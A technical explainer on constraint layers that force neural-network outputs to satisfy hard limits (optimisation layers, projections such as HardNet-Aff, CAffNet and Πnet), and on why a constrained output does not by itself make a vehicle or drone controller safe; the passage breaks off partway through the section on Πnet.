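# Enforcing hard output constraints in neural networks, and whether the guarantees can support safety-critical use

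## Hard output constraints and the argument from a constrained output to a safe system

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input x, such as a camera image or a row of sensor readings, and returns an output y = f(x), such as a steering angle. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a set of examples are close, on average, to the desired ones. This procedure doesn't rule out any particular output, but many of the tasks engineers give networks have limits that every output must obey. For example, a steering command must not make the car skid, and a power grid schedule must match supply to demand. Researchers have therefore built networks whose final stage, called a constraint layer, forces every output to obey these limits.

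Hard output constraints are attractive for machines that can injure people because they keep the output within a permitted set. Concluding from this that the machine is safe requires several premises besides the constraint layer itself, and most of the difficulty lies in those premises.

### Why an accurate network still breaks limits

A lane-keeping system steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. The International Organization for Standardization's *Intelligent transport systems — Lane keeping assistance systems (LKAS)* gives 3 m/s² as an example limit on the sideways acceleration that such a system may cause. Suppose the best command on some bend produces 2.98 m/s², and a network has learned to match that acceleration to within 0.05 m/s². Although the network is very good, its command may well produce 3.02 m/s² on this bend, which exceeds the limit.

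More training reduces a network's error but can still leave constraint violations. The universal approximation theorem states that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that such a network can still break a limit that its target function obeys, especially where the target only just obeys it.

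A low data error is little evidence that a network satisfies its constraints. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) includes a chemical engineering example, a distillation process with known physical equations. An ordinary network fitted the data with a mean squared error of about 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ but violated the equations by about 0.24. The two figures need not be on the same scale, and an equation that multiplies outputs together or weights them heavily can turn small errors into a large residual.

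Training a network only on examples that obey the limits does not ensure that its outputs will obey them either. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to fly a simulated drone through mazes by imitating an expert controller. The training set held about 83,000 of the expert's acceleration commands, all within the safety limits. In flight, about two fifths of the network's commands still fell outside those limits, and a constraint layer had to correct them.

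### Feasible sets

The feasible set C(x) is the set of outputs that satisfy all the constraints for the input x. A hard constraint is a condition that the output y must meet for every input, by construction, so that y always lies in C(x). The feasible set may be the same for all inputs or depend on the input. In lane keeping, for example, it can depend on speed. Sideways acceleration equals v²κ, where v is the speed and κ is the curvature of the path (one divided by the radius of the turn), so a limit of 3 m/s² permits curvatures up to 3/v². The tightest permitted turn has a radius of 133 metres at 20 m/s and 300 metres at 30 m/s.

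Constraints can also be either inequalities, which keep a quantity below or above a level, or equalities, which fix it exactly. Equalities are much harder to meet by chance. In the plane, the inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 allows half of all points, while the equality y₁ + y₂ = 1 allows only a line, and almost any error moves the output off it. Min and Azizan trained networks to solve optimisation problems with 50 constraints of each type. In testing, a network trained with penalties for violations met all the inequalities but missed all 50 equalities by small amounts.

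The shape of the feasible set matters as much as its size. Each command to a car can be plotted as a point on a graph, with steering on the horizontal axis and braking on the vertical. Separate limits on steering and braking form a rectangle. But a tyre has limited grip to share between turning and slowing, so a more realistic limit cuts off the rectangle's upper corners and leaves roughly half a disc. Both shapes are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the shape stays inside it. If there is a fallen branch in the road, steering left or right clears it, but the commands in between hit it. The feasible set is then split into two pieces, and it is not convex because a line from one piece to the other crosses the gap. Averaging two commands that clear the branch can therefore produce one that hits it.

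Many constraint layers depend on convexity. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) requires the feasible set C(x) to be convex, non-empty and closed (it includes its own boundary) for every x. The raw output then has exactly one nearest feasible point, and the layer moves it there. For split sets like the one around the branch, *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes the feasible region as a union of flat-sided convex pieces and trains a second network to choose the piece.

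The sigmoid and softmax functions are familiar constraint layers, though few people call them that. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), returns a number between 0 and 1 for any z, so a designer who wants an output between a and b can compute a + (b − a) times the sigmoid of z. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides each result by their total, so the outputs are non-negative and sum to one. Classifiers use it to return probabilities. Both constraints hold for any weights, including the random ones at the start of training. A sigmoid can even enforce the curvature limit above, since the bounds ±3/v² are easy to compute from the speed. It cannot directly enforce the half-disc, because the permitted steering depends on the braking that the same network outputs. The more elaborate layers are meant for coupled limits like this.

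### Penalties compared with constraints

The older and easier method changes the training loss but not the network's structure. The designer adds a penalty to the ordinary error. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by some measure of how far the outputs violate the limit. This is a soft constraint, because training encourages the network to respect the limit but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will.

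A penalty can fail even on the examples used for training. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which the task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where the sine is exactly 0.5 and the cosine is about 0.87. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x), where c ≥ 0 is the penalty weight. This function is concave on the interval for every c, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and never at π/6. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. For c above 1 it is at 0, where the sine is within the limit but the cosine is 1, higher than necessary.

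In practice, the more common problem is finding an acceptable coefficient. The same paper describes training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. Each of 20 coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, either missed the target or overshot it and lost accuracy, though the paper notes that a finer search might have found one that worked. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it while the constraint fails, hit the target for 15 of 20 settings. The paper's third objection, about accountability, probably matters most for safety. An outsider can check the level that a constraint states, but with a penalty, someone can relax the requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning.

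Penalties remain better than constraints for expressing preferences. A smooth ride, for example, can be traded against journey time, and any sharp limit on discomfort would be arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and also accept that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data.

That last concession shows that the word "hard" is ambiguous. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (Márquez-Neila, Salzmann and Fua, 2017) used it for conditions that training had to satisfy on a finite set of images. The network estimated the positions of a person's joints from a photograph, and penalties gave better results than the hard constraints with far less computation. Even a perfect solution to the training problem would have guaranteed the conditions only on the images in that set. A constraint layer, by contrast, runs on every new input.

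Another experiment by Min and Azizan shows how much that difference can matter on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to fit a one-dimensional function using 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested them on points between −2 and 2, with some regions forbidden. The plain network's worst violation averaged 3.16 over five runs. Adding a penalty raised that average to 3.70, while the network with a constraint layer had no violations. This is a toy problem, and the layer was given the forbidden regions for the whole range in advance. But a deployed machine also receives inputs unlike its training data, where the penalty has no further effect.

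### The closed loop

The outputs discussed so far were independent of each other, but each command a controller sends changes the conditions for the next one. Adaptive cruise control is a familiar example. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Adaptive cruise control systems* (2018) describes a controller that receives the distance to the vehicle in front, the motion of its own car and the driver's settings, and sends commands to the actuators, the parts that drive and brake the car. The car's movement then changes the distance, which the controller receives as input for its next command.

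The state s is the information about the machine and its surroundings needed to predict what happens next, which here is the gap and the two speeds. The command u is the network's output after any correction. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the command, s′ = F(s, u). The network's input x is only a measurement of the state and may be inaccurate. The controller and the machine together form the closed loop.

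Small errors can compound in a control loop, where each output affects later inputs, but not across separate predictions. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey networks that map sensor data to steering and throttle or to a planned path. They note that once such a network drifts from the expert's behaviour, it may reach states that are rare in its training data, where it errs further, until the car leaves its route or collides. They list safety assurance while the system is running among the field's open problems.

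### The argument and its premises

With these terms, the reasoning that leads from a constraint layer to a safe machine looks like this:

1. At every step a feasible output exists, and the layer finds it in time.
2. If the command obeys the constraint at each step, the system stays safe at all later steps.
3. The layer computes the constraint from the true state and a correct model of the machine.
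4. The constraint captures what makes the machine's behaviour dangerous.

Conclusion: the system is safe.

A constraint layer receives a set and returns a point in it, so at best it can guarantee the part of premise 1 about finding a point. Whether the set contains any point depends on the machine's situation and on whoever wrote the limits. No operation on the output can change what a given command does to the machine, whether the measurements used to define the set are right, or whether the limits describe the danger.

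Grontas and colleagues compute the nearest feasible point by repeated approximation and stop after a set number of iterations. The result satisfies the equality constraints but may satisfy the inequality constraints only approximately. For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) proves that its layer can satisfy the constraints to any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions. Whether a small remaining violation matters depends on the machine that uses the output.

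Premise 2 can fail even when every command satisfies its constraint. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its only constraint is that it may brake no harder than 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop. If it holds its speed until a stationary lorry is 40 metres ahead, it will hit the lorry without ever breaking the limit. Preventing this requires a constraint that accounts for future states, such as one built from a control barrier function, a function of the state that turns "stay in the safe set" into a condition on the current command.

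The drone of Findeisen and colleagues had such a constraint, and it is a fair test of how far the argument holds. Their planner covered each route with overlapping cells of free space, and the layer permitted only accelerations that would keep the drone in its current cell at the next step. Out of 1,296 flights through 72 narrow mazes, a network trained without the layer collided with a wall in 18. The collisions stopped once the researchers attached the layer to this trained network, though fewer flights reached the goal. With untrained weights, every flight hit a wall unless the layer was added, in which case all of them avoided the walls but none reached the goal.

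When the researchers then added gusts of wind, some of the drones left their cells even though every acceleration applied to them was still feasible. This did not contradict any theorem, because the guarantee of clearance covers only the nominal motion, which the model predicts without wind. The result is a failure of premise 3. It also bears on premise 1, because the researchers' assurance that a suitable acceleration exists applies only to a drone inside its cell.

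Wrong measurements can be as harmful as a wrong model. If the lane-keeping car travels at 30 m/s but its sensor reads 27 m/s, the layer will permit a curvature of 3/27² m⁻¹, and the car can corner at about 3.7 m/s² while its software records that it is within the limit of 3 m/s².

A false premise removes one reason to believe a machine is safe, but the machine may still be safe for other reasons. In Min and Azizan's simulation of a wheeled vehicle steering around obstacles, a penalty-trained network violated the safety constraints but still appeared to miss the obstacles, because the constraints were stricter than avoiding a collision required.

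Premise 4 fails in the opposite case, when every command satisfies the limits but the limits do not cover the danger. The cruise-control standard does not require a system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, so a car can meet the standard and still drive into a parked car. openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, relies on the driver to notice such dangers. Its documentation page *Safety* sets steering limits under which the car needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move one metre sideways. These limits are meant to give the driver time to react, and the page calls an alert driver "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use. A company blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, adds that none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. It depends on the driver and on separate code that enforces the limits.

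## Network layers that solve an optimisation problem

An optimisation layer can enforce coupled limits such as a tyre's shared limit on steering and braking. Earlier layers of the network set up a small constrained problem, a solver finds the best point that satisfies the constraints, and that point becomes the output.

The difficulty is in training, which relies on the gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, working backwards from the loss, so every layer needs a rule for its derivative, and a solver has no obvious one. Amos and Kolter (2017) derived such a rule in *OptNet*, and many later designs keep their method but change the solver or widen the class of problems.

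### OptNet's quadratic program

OptNet's layer solves a quadratic program (QP), which means minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints:

minimise ½ zᵀQz + qᵀz, subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h.

The layer outputs the solution z, a list of n numbers. The matrix Q and the vector q define the cost of each candidate output. Each row of A and b defines one equality constraint, and each row of G and h one inequality constraint. Q must be positive semidefinite, meaning that the cost never curves downwards, so the problem is convex. Any of the six coefficients may depend on the previous layer's values. In a controller, for example, earlier layers might compute q from a camera image while an engineer writes G and h.

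The smallest useful case has one variable. Suppose earlier layers propose a sideways acceleration p, as a fraction of the 3 m/s² limit for lane keeping, and the layer solves

minimise ½(z − p)², subject to z ≤ 1.

Apart from a constant, this is the QP with Q = 1, q = −p, G = 1 and h = 1. Its solution is min(p, 1), so a proposal of 0.7 stays the same and a proposal of 1.2 becomes 1. This problem doesn't need a solver, but larger layers behave the same way during training.

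### The optimality conditions

With many variables there is usually no formula like min(p, 1). The solver instead looks for a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These add a number called a multiplier for every constraint, ν for the equalities and λ for the inequalities, which measures how hard the constraint pushes the solution away from the point of lowest cost. For a convex QP, z is optimal exactly when some multipliers satisfy all of these conditions:

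- Qz + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0, so the pull of the cost balances the push of the constraints.
- Az = b and Gz ≤ h, so z is feasible.
- λ ≥ 0, so an inequality can only push inwards.
- λᵢ(Gz − h)ᵢ = 0 for each inequality i, so a limit pushes only if the solution touches it. This is complementary slackness.

In the one-variable case, the first condition is z − p + λ = 0 and the last is λ(z − 1) = 0. A proposal of 0.7 gives z = 0.7 and λ = 0. A proposal of 1.2 gives z = 1 and λ = 0.2, which is the amount the layer subtracted from the proposal.

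OptNet finds the solution with an interior-point method. The method relaxes complementary slackness to λ(1 − z) = μ for a small positive μ, takes a step towards solving the equations, and repeats with a smaller μ. For p = 1.2, the relaxed equations give z ≈ 0.959 at μ = 0.01 and z ≈ 0.9995 at μ = 0.0001, so z approaches its limit of 1 from below. The solver stops when the remaining errors fall below its tolerance. Solving a system of linear equations at each step takes most of the computing time.

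### Gradients from the optimality conditions

Amos and Kolter obtain the derivative from the KKT conditions themselves. If the coefficients change by small amounts dQ, dq, dA, db, dG and dh, the solution and its multipliers must change by amounts dz, dλ and dν that keep the equations true:

Q dz + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −(dQ z + dq + dGᵀλ + dAᵀν)

diag(λ)G dz + diag(Gz − h) dλ = −diag(λ)(dG z − dh)

A dz = −(dA z − db)

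Here diag(λ) is the matrix with the entries of λ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solver has already found z, λ and ν, so these are linear equations in the three unknown changes. The technique is called implicit differentiation because it differentiates an equation that the solution satisfies, without needing a formula for the solution.

For the one-variable layer, the system reduces to dz + dλ = dp and λ dz + (z − 1) dλ = 0. When p < 1, λ is zero and z − 1 is not, so dλ = 0, dz = dp, and the derivative of the output with respect to p is 1. When p > 1, z − 1 is zero and λ is positive, so dz = 0 and the derivative is 0. Such an example therefore provides no training signal for improving p. At p = 1, both λ and z − 1 are zero, and the second equation reduces to 0 = 0. The derivative is undefined there because the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

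Amos and Kolter prove that such kinks are rare if Q is positive definite (the cost curves upwards in every direction) and no equality is redundant. The layer then has an ordinary derivative for all coefficients except a set of measure zero, which a random draw would hit with probability zero.

Backpropagation doesn't need every one of these derivatives separately. It needs only their combined effect on the loss ℓ. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output z, one solve with the transposed system is enough:

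Q d_z + Gᵀdiag(λ) d_λ + Aᵀd_ν = −g

G d_z + diag(Gz − h) d_λ = 0

A d_z = 0

The gradients then follow by multiplication. For example, ∂ℓ/∂q = d_z, ∂ℓ/∂b = −d_ν and ∂ℓ/∂h = −diag(λ) d_λ. Computing them adds little computation because the interior-point solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix, breaking it into simpler matrices that make solving fast. Factorising takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, while reusing the factors takes time proportional to its square.

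### From quadratic programs to convex programs

A QP has flat-sided constraints, so it can only approximate the tyre's rounded limit with a polygon. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, extended the method to a much larger class of convex problems and released it as a software library, CVXPYlayers. The user writes the objective and constraints in ordinary mathematical notation, and the software translates them into a cone program, a standard form that allows both flat constraints and curved ones such as "the length of this vector is at most t". The tyre limit has that form, with the sideways and braking accelerations as the vector.

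The layer runs in three stages. A linear map turns the parameters into the coefficients of the cone program, a solver finds the solution, and another linear map extracts the variables the user asked for. The backward pass goes through the stages in reverse, using implicit differentiation for the solver. To keep the first and last stages linear, the library restricts how parameters may appear. For instance, it rejects the product of two parameters, though the user can usually rewrite the problem to avoid such a product.

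Where the solution has no derivative, the library substitutes a least-squares solution of the linear system. For the one-variable equations at p = 1, this gives a slope of ½, halfway between the slopes on either side. This is a reasonable substitute for the derivative during training, and it does not affect whether the output is feasible.

### Implicit differentiation or unrolling

The alternative to implicit differentiation is unrolling, which treats each solver iteration as a network layer and backpropagates through all of them. It works with any solver whose steps have derivatives, but it needs more memory than implicit differentiation. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) explains that the backward pass visits the iterations in reverse order, so the program must store every intermediate point. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Checkpointing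 reduces memory use by storing only some of the points and recomputing the others, but this takes more time.

Implicit differentiation needs only the solver's final point. *Theseus* (2022), which describes a library for nonlinear optimisation layers, compares it with unrolling. Peak memory rose linearly with the number of solver iterations under unrolling but stayed at about 22 MB under implicit differentiation. Implicit differentiation also gave better results on test data, but its training loss oscillated, so it may need more careful tuning.

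Unrolling gives the exact derivative of the point where the solver stopped, which may be a poor estimate of the derivative at the true solution. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that this estimate can get worse before it gets better. If each iteration multiplies the error in the solution by at most ρ, the paper's bound on the error in the derivative contains the term kρᵏ⁻¹ after k iterations. For ρ = 0.9, this term starts at 1, rises to almost 4 around the tenth iteration and doesn't drop below 1 again until the thirty-fifth. The paper's experiments with gradient descent show a similar rise and fall. Differentiating only the later iterations reduces the early rise and saves memory.

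*Residual-Controlled Douglas--Rachford Splitting for Differentiable Solver Layers* (2026) notes that the extra linear solve in implicit differentiation can be computationally intensive and numerically sensitive. The one-variable layer suggests one source of this sensitivity. Near p = 1, both λ and z − 1 are close to zero, so the linear system is close to having no unique solution.

The choice between the two affects how well the network trains, but whether the output satisfies the constraints depends only on the forward pass. The choice can still affect the constraints in practice, because a designer who unrolls the solver has a reason to stop it after a few iterations, and stopping early can leave constraints violated.

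### Computing cost

OptNet's solver was about 26 times faster than Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a batch of 128 QPs with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each. It took 0.18 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), while Gurobi took 4.7 seconds on an ordinary processor. The advantage came from solving the whole batch in parallel. This is smaller than the speedup claimed in the paper's introduction, which is "over 100 times faster" than Gurobi and CPLEX, another commercial solver. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at just under 1,000 variables, and "substantially less" for real-time use, because ten times as many variables means roughly a thousand times as much work.

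Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers*, set a lower limit, describing OptNet as practical for fewer than about 100 variables. Their own layer uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which solves the QP by repeating two easier steps. The first solves the problem with its equalities but without its bounds, and the second clips each variable to its bounds. The method keeps a running total of the difference between the two results and uses it to bring them together. The first step uses the same matrix every time, so the matrix needs to be factorised only once. Butler and Kwon then apply implicit differentiation to the point where the iterations converge, which gives a linear system about a third the size of the KKT system.

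On 128 problems with 1,000 variables each, OptNet took 150 seconds and Butler and Kwon's ADMM layer took less than 10. Below 100 variables the difference was negligible. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OptNet, since its speed depends on a GPU and Butler and Kwon ran everything on a single processor thread. The ADMM layer is also less general, since the only inequalities it accepts are upper and lower bounds on each variable.

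Neither ceiling applies to current software. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) extended implicit differentiation to problems with a quadratic cost and cone constraints, with code that runs on GPUs. *CuClarabel* (Chen, Tse and colleagues, 2026) moved a general interior-point solver for such problems to the GPU. CVXPYlayers, which solved problems on the CPU in 2019, can now use CuClarabel or Moreau, a licensed GPU solver, according to CVXPYlayers' *Solve and differentiate Convex Optimization problems on the GPU*.

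The best figures for a single large problem come from finance. In *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, Zhao, Zaretskiy and colleagues (2026) divide money among 5,000 assets by solving a QP. Their GPU solver takes 24 milliseconds to re-solve the problem with new data, compared with 98 for a solver that runs the same algorithm on the CPU. Solving and differentiating together is 101 to 137 times faster than with CVXPYlayers, but that baseline ran on the CPU, and Zhao and colleagues claim no advantage over CuClarabel.

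Robotics more often requires solving thousands of small problems at once. In *CuPIQP*, Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026) solved up to 16,384 QPs in a batch, up to 18.8 times faster than Moreau, with every constraint violation below 10⁻⁶. They also trained a controller for a small simulated drone that plans its next second of flight by solving a QP, applies the first command and then plans again. One training step involved 10,240 of these QPs. Solving them took 0.91 seconds, and the backward pass took another 0.07 seconds. That is about 11,000 QPs solved per second, compared with about 700 in OptNet's test, although the problems and hardware differed.

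These gains shorten training more than they help a machine in operation. A car's controller solves one small problem at each time step, so it has no batch of problems for a GPU to solve in parallel. In tests by Song and colleagues, a solver running on eight CPU cores was faster than theirs for small batches.

### Who sets the constraints

If a feasible point exists and the solver finishes, the output satisfies Az = b and Gz ≤ h to within the solver's tolerance. This guarantee does not depend on the objective coefficients Q and q, so a network can learn them freely. How useful the guarantee is depends on where A, b, G and h come from.

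The guarantee is clearest when the designer fixes the constraint in advance. Song and colleagues let training adjust twelve cost weights for their drone, but not the limits on each rotor's thrust, which they fixed at 0 and 0.149 newtons. Training cut the average position error from 187 to 55 millimetres. The limits on the drone's tilt and speed of rotation were weaker. To ensure that a solution always existed, they added slack variables that let the drone exceed these limits while incurring a penalty, so the guarantee covers only thrust.

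Other controllers also keep the constraints fixed and learn other parts of the problem. In a control example by Agrawal and colleagues, the commands had to stay within a ball of radius 1, and training adjusted only the cost function. This reduced the average running cost by about 40%. In *Learning to Sequence and Blend Robot Skills via Differentiable Optimization*, Jaquier, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use demonstrations to learn how much weight each of a robot's skills should have at each moment of a task. Constraints such as joint limits come from the robot's construction.

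A constraint can also depend on the input through a formula that the designer wrote, such as the curvature limit 3/v². Song and colleagues use one for robot arms. If a joint is at angle θ and must stay between θ_min and θ_max, the layer permits a change Δθ with 0.95(θ_min − θ) ≤ Δθ ≤ 0.95(θ_max − θ). Each move then covers at most 95% of the remaining distance to either limit. This guarantee also has a definite meaning, but it depends on how accurately the angle is measured. It becomes much weaker if a trained network supplies the value used in the formula, for example by estimating the distance to a lorry from a camera image. OptNet's general form allows this with no visible change to the layer, since G and h may come from any earlier layer.

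A network can also learn the constraints themselves from data. Amos and Kolter trained an OptNet layer on 9,000 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules. The layer required its outputs to be non-negative and to satisfy Az = b, where the matrix A was learned in training. It learned "most of the correct hard constraints" within three passes through the data and did much better on new puzzles than a conventional network. This is an impressive way to learn structure, but it provides almost no guarantee, because the layer's output is certain to satisfy only the equations that training happened to produce. The finished grid may not satisfy even those equations, because Amos and Kolter filled each cell with the highest-scoring digit after the layer had run.

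The gradient formulas also show that training can loosen a learned limit to fit data that violate it. Suppose the limit h in the one-variable layer is learned, and a human driver in the training data took a bend at 1.1 times the original limit. If the network proposes 1.1, the layer returns 1. With the loss ½(z − 1.1)², the derivative with respect to h is −0.1, so training raises the limit to fit the driver. If the drivers and the network's proposals all stay below the limit, λ and the derivative with respect to h are both zero, so the data provide no information about where the limit should be.

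An engineer could still learn a constraint from data, then check and freeze it before the machine goes into use. It would then be as good as any other fixed constraint. But a large matrix of learned numbers is hard to check. Amos and Kolter point out that rescaling a row of a constraint matrix together with its right-hand side leaves the solution unchanged, so very different matrices can express the same rule.

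## Projection and rescaling onto convex feasible sets

An optimisation layer can minimise any convex quadratic cost, but many networks don't need this generality. If the earlier layers already produce a sensible output, a projection layer is enough, since it only has to move the output into the feasible set when it lies outside. The best-known kind, orthogonal projection, moves the raw output y to the nearest feasible point in Euclidean distance, which for linear constraints means solving a QP with the cost ½‖z − y‖². This cost is so simple that a short formula can sometimes replace the solver. Other layers reduce computation by returning a feasible point that isn't the nearest one.

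### One linear constraint

The inequality aᵀz ≤ b describes a half-space, which in the plane is everything on one side of a line. The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary and points away from the feasible side. For this single constraint, the KKT conditions are

z − y + λa = 0, λ ≥ 0, aᵀz ≤ b, λ(aᵀz − b) = 0.

The first equation gives z = y − λa, so any move is at right angles to the boundary. If y already satisfies the constraint, λ is zero and the output stays where it is. If not, the solution lies on the boundary, so aᵀ(y − λa) = b and λ = (aᵀy − b)/‖a‖². One formula covers both cases:

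P(y) = y − a · max(0, aᵀy − b)/‖a‖²

Min and Azizan give an example in which the second output must not exceed the first, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The raw output (3, 5) breaks the limit by 2, and ‖a‖² is also 2, so the layer subtracts a once and returns (4, 4). The calculation takes a few multiplications and no iteration. The method also works when a and b depend on the network's input, provided a is never zero.

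### Several linear constraints at once

Applying the formula to one constraint after another can fail, because correcting for one can violate another. Suppose the first output in the example must also be at most 0. The raw output (0, 2) meets that limit, but the correction for the other constraint moves it to (1, 1), which exceeds it.

HardNet-Aff, Min and Azizan's layer for linear constraints, corrects all the violations together. It takes constraints of the form l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x), where each row of A has a lower and an upper limit. Setting a limit to infinity leaves that side open, and setting l equal to u gives an equality. The layer returns

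P(y) = y + A⁺[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

and the maximum applies to each row separately. The bracket contains the change that each row needs, which is zero for a row within its limits. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying P(y) by A gives Ay plus the bracket. Every violated row therefore lands exactly on its limit, and every satisfied row keeps its value.

The formula requires a feasible point for every input and full row rank in A(x), meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A(x) therefore cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. Full row rank also makes it easy to check whether a feasible point exists. The constrained quantities can then take any combination of values, so there is a feasible point whenever no lower limit exceeds the corresponding upper limit.

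HardNet-Aff doesn't generally return the nearest feasible point. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, and the raw output is (2, −1), which violates only the first. Orthogonal projection lowers y₁ to 0 and returns (0, −1). HardNet-Aff also lowers y₁ to 0, but raises y₂ only to keep the sum at 1, and returns (0, 1). Both points are feasible, but orthogonal projection moves the output by 2 and HardNet-Aff moves it by about 2.8. Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection because the output moves parallel to the boundary of each constraint it already satisfies.

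The difference grows when two constraints are nearly parallel. If the second limit is y₁ + 0.1y₂ ≤ 2, orthogonal projection still returns (0, −1), but HardNet-Aff keeps y₁ + 0.1y₂ at 1.9 and so returns (0, 19). In a controller, correcting one command that exceeds its limit could cause a much larger change in another that was well within its limits. The two methods agree if the rows of A are perpendicular or if all the constraints are equalities.

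Min and Azizan tested HardNet-Aff on two problems that don't involve control. The first was the function-fitting task with forbidden regions. HardNet-Aff had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network and 2.36 for the one trained with a penalty. DC3, a method that reduces violations by repeated gradient steps, had an error of 1.15 and a worst violation of 2.31. DC3 took 6.0 milliseconds on the 401 test points, compared with 0.9 for HardNet-Aff and 0.14 for the plain network. With only one output, the HardNet-Aff layer just clips a number to an interval, and much of its accuracy here probably comes from being given the forbidden regions in advance.

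The second problem is a better test of coupled constraints. Networks with 100 outputs learned to minimise a quadratic function plus a weighted sum of sines, subject to 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. The input set the right-hand sides of the equalities, and Min and Azizan chose the inequality limits so that a feasible point always existed. They trained on 10,000 inputs with no solutions supplied, using the objective function as the loss.

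| Method | Average cost (lower is better) | Worst inequality violation | Worst equality violation | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT, a conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms |

The plain network reaches a lower objective value than the solver only because it ignores the constraints. HardNet-Aff came within about 1.3% of the solver's objective value in under a hundredth of the time, although it took 22 minutes to train, compared with just over one minute for the plain network. The problem has 100 constraint rows and 100 outputs, which is the most rows the rank condition allows for that many outputs, so the formula would not apply if one more constraint were added.

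### More constraints than outputs

Real machines often have more constraints than outputs. A car with two commands, steering and braking, may have upper and lower limits on each, a limit on the change since the last command and a separate limit for every obstacle. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank condition by trying many small projections and keeping the best one.

If the raw output is feasible, CAffNet returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it goes through subsets of the constraints, each no larger than the number of outputs. For each subset, it treats the inequalities as equations, Sy = c, and computes a candidate:

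y − S⁺(Sy − c) + (I − S⁺S)w

The first two terms give the nearest point that satisfies the equations. The last term moves that point along the solutions by an amount that depends on w, the output of a second trained network. CAffNet then discards candidates that violate any of the original constraints and returns the remaining one closest to y. Zhao and colleagues prove that at least one candidate satisfies all the constraints whenever the feasible set is non-empty.

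The limits y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 have three non-empty subsets. For the raw output (2, −1) with w = 0, the first limit alone gives (0, −1), the second alone gives (2.5, −0.5), and both together give (0, 2). The second candidate breaks the first limit, and of the other two, (0, −1) is closer to the raw output. It is the orthogonal projection, as the result always is when w is zero. With a non-zero w, training can lead to a different point on the same edge, such as (0, −0.5), if that serves the task better.

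This approach slows down quickly as constraints are added, since m constraints can have up to 2ᵐ − 1 subsets. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a small version of the optimisation problem above, with 5 outputs, 3 equalities and 5 inequalities. Counting each equality as two inequalities gives 11 constraints and 1,023 subsets to try. CAffNet had no violations, while HardNet-Aff, applied outside its conditions, missed almost every equality by up to about 0.014. But CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds on the 1,000 test problems, compared with 1.8 for HardNet-Aff. A reduced version that tries only single constraints and the largest subsets took 714 milliseconds. For Min and Azizan's problem with 100 outputs, even the reduced version would have more than 10⁴⁰ subsets to try.

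Small control problems suit the method better. Zhao and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot with two commands, limits on its position, heading and speed, and three obstacles. The robot satisfied every constraint and got near the goal when using CAffNet, but hit an obstacle when using HardNet-Aff. CAffNet's average cost was nearly twice as high, which is unsurprising because HardNet-Aff violated the constraints. They also warn that CAffNet's commands can jump, because a tiny change in the raw output can change which candidate is closest.

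### Πnet's repeated projections

Grontas and colleagues compute the orthogonal projection for large problems without trying subsets. Their layer, Πnet, splits the feasible set into two simpler sets and alternates between them, a technique called operator splitting.

Suppose the constraints are Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u. Πnet adds an auxiliary variable v that stands for Cy and defines two sets of pairs (y, v):

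- 𝒜 contains the pairs with Ey = q and v = Cy. This set is flat, so projecting onto it takes only matrix multiplications.
- 𝒦 contains the pairs with l ≤ v ≤ u. This set is a box, so projecting onto it means clipping each entry of v.

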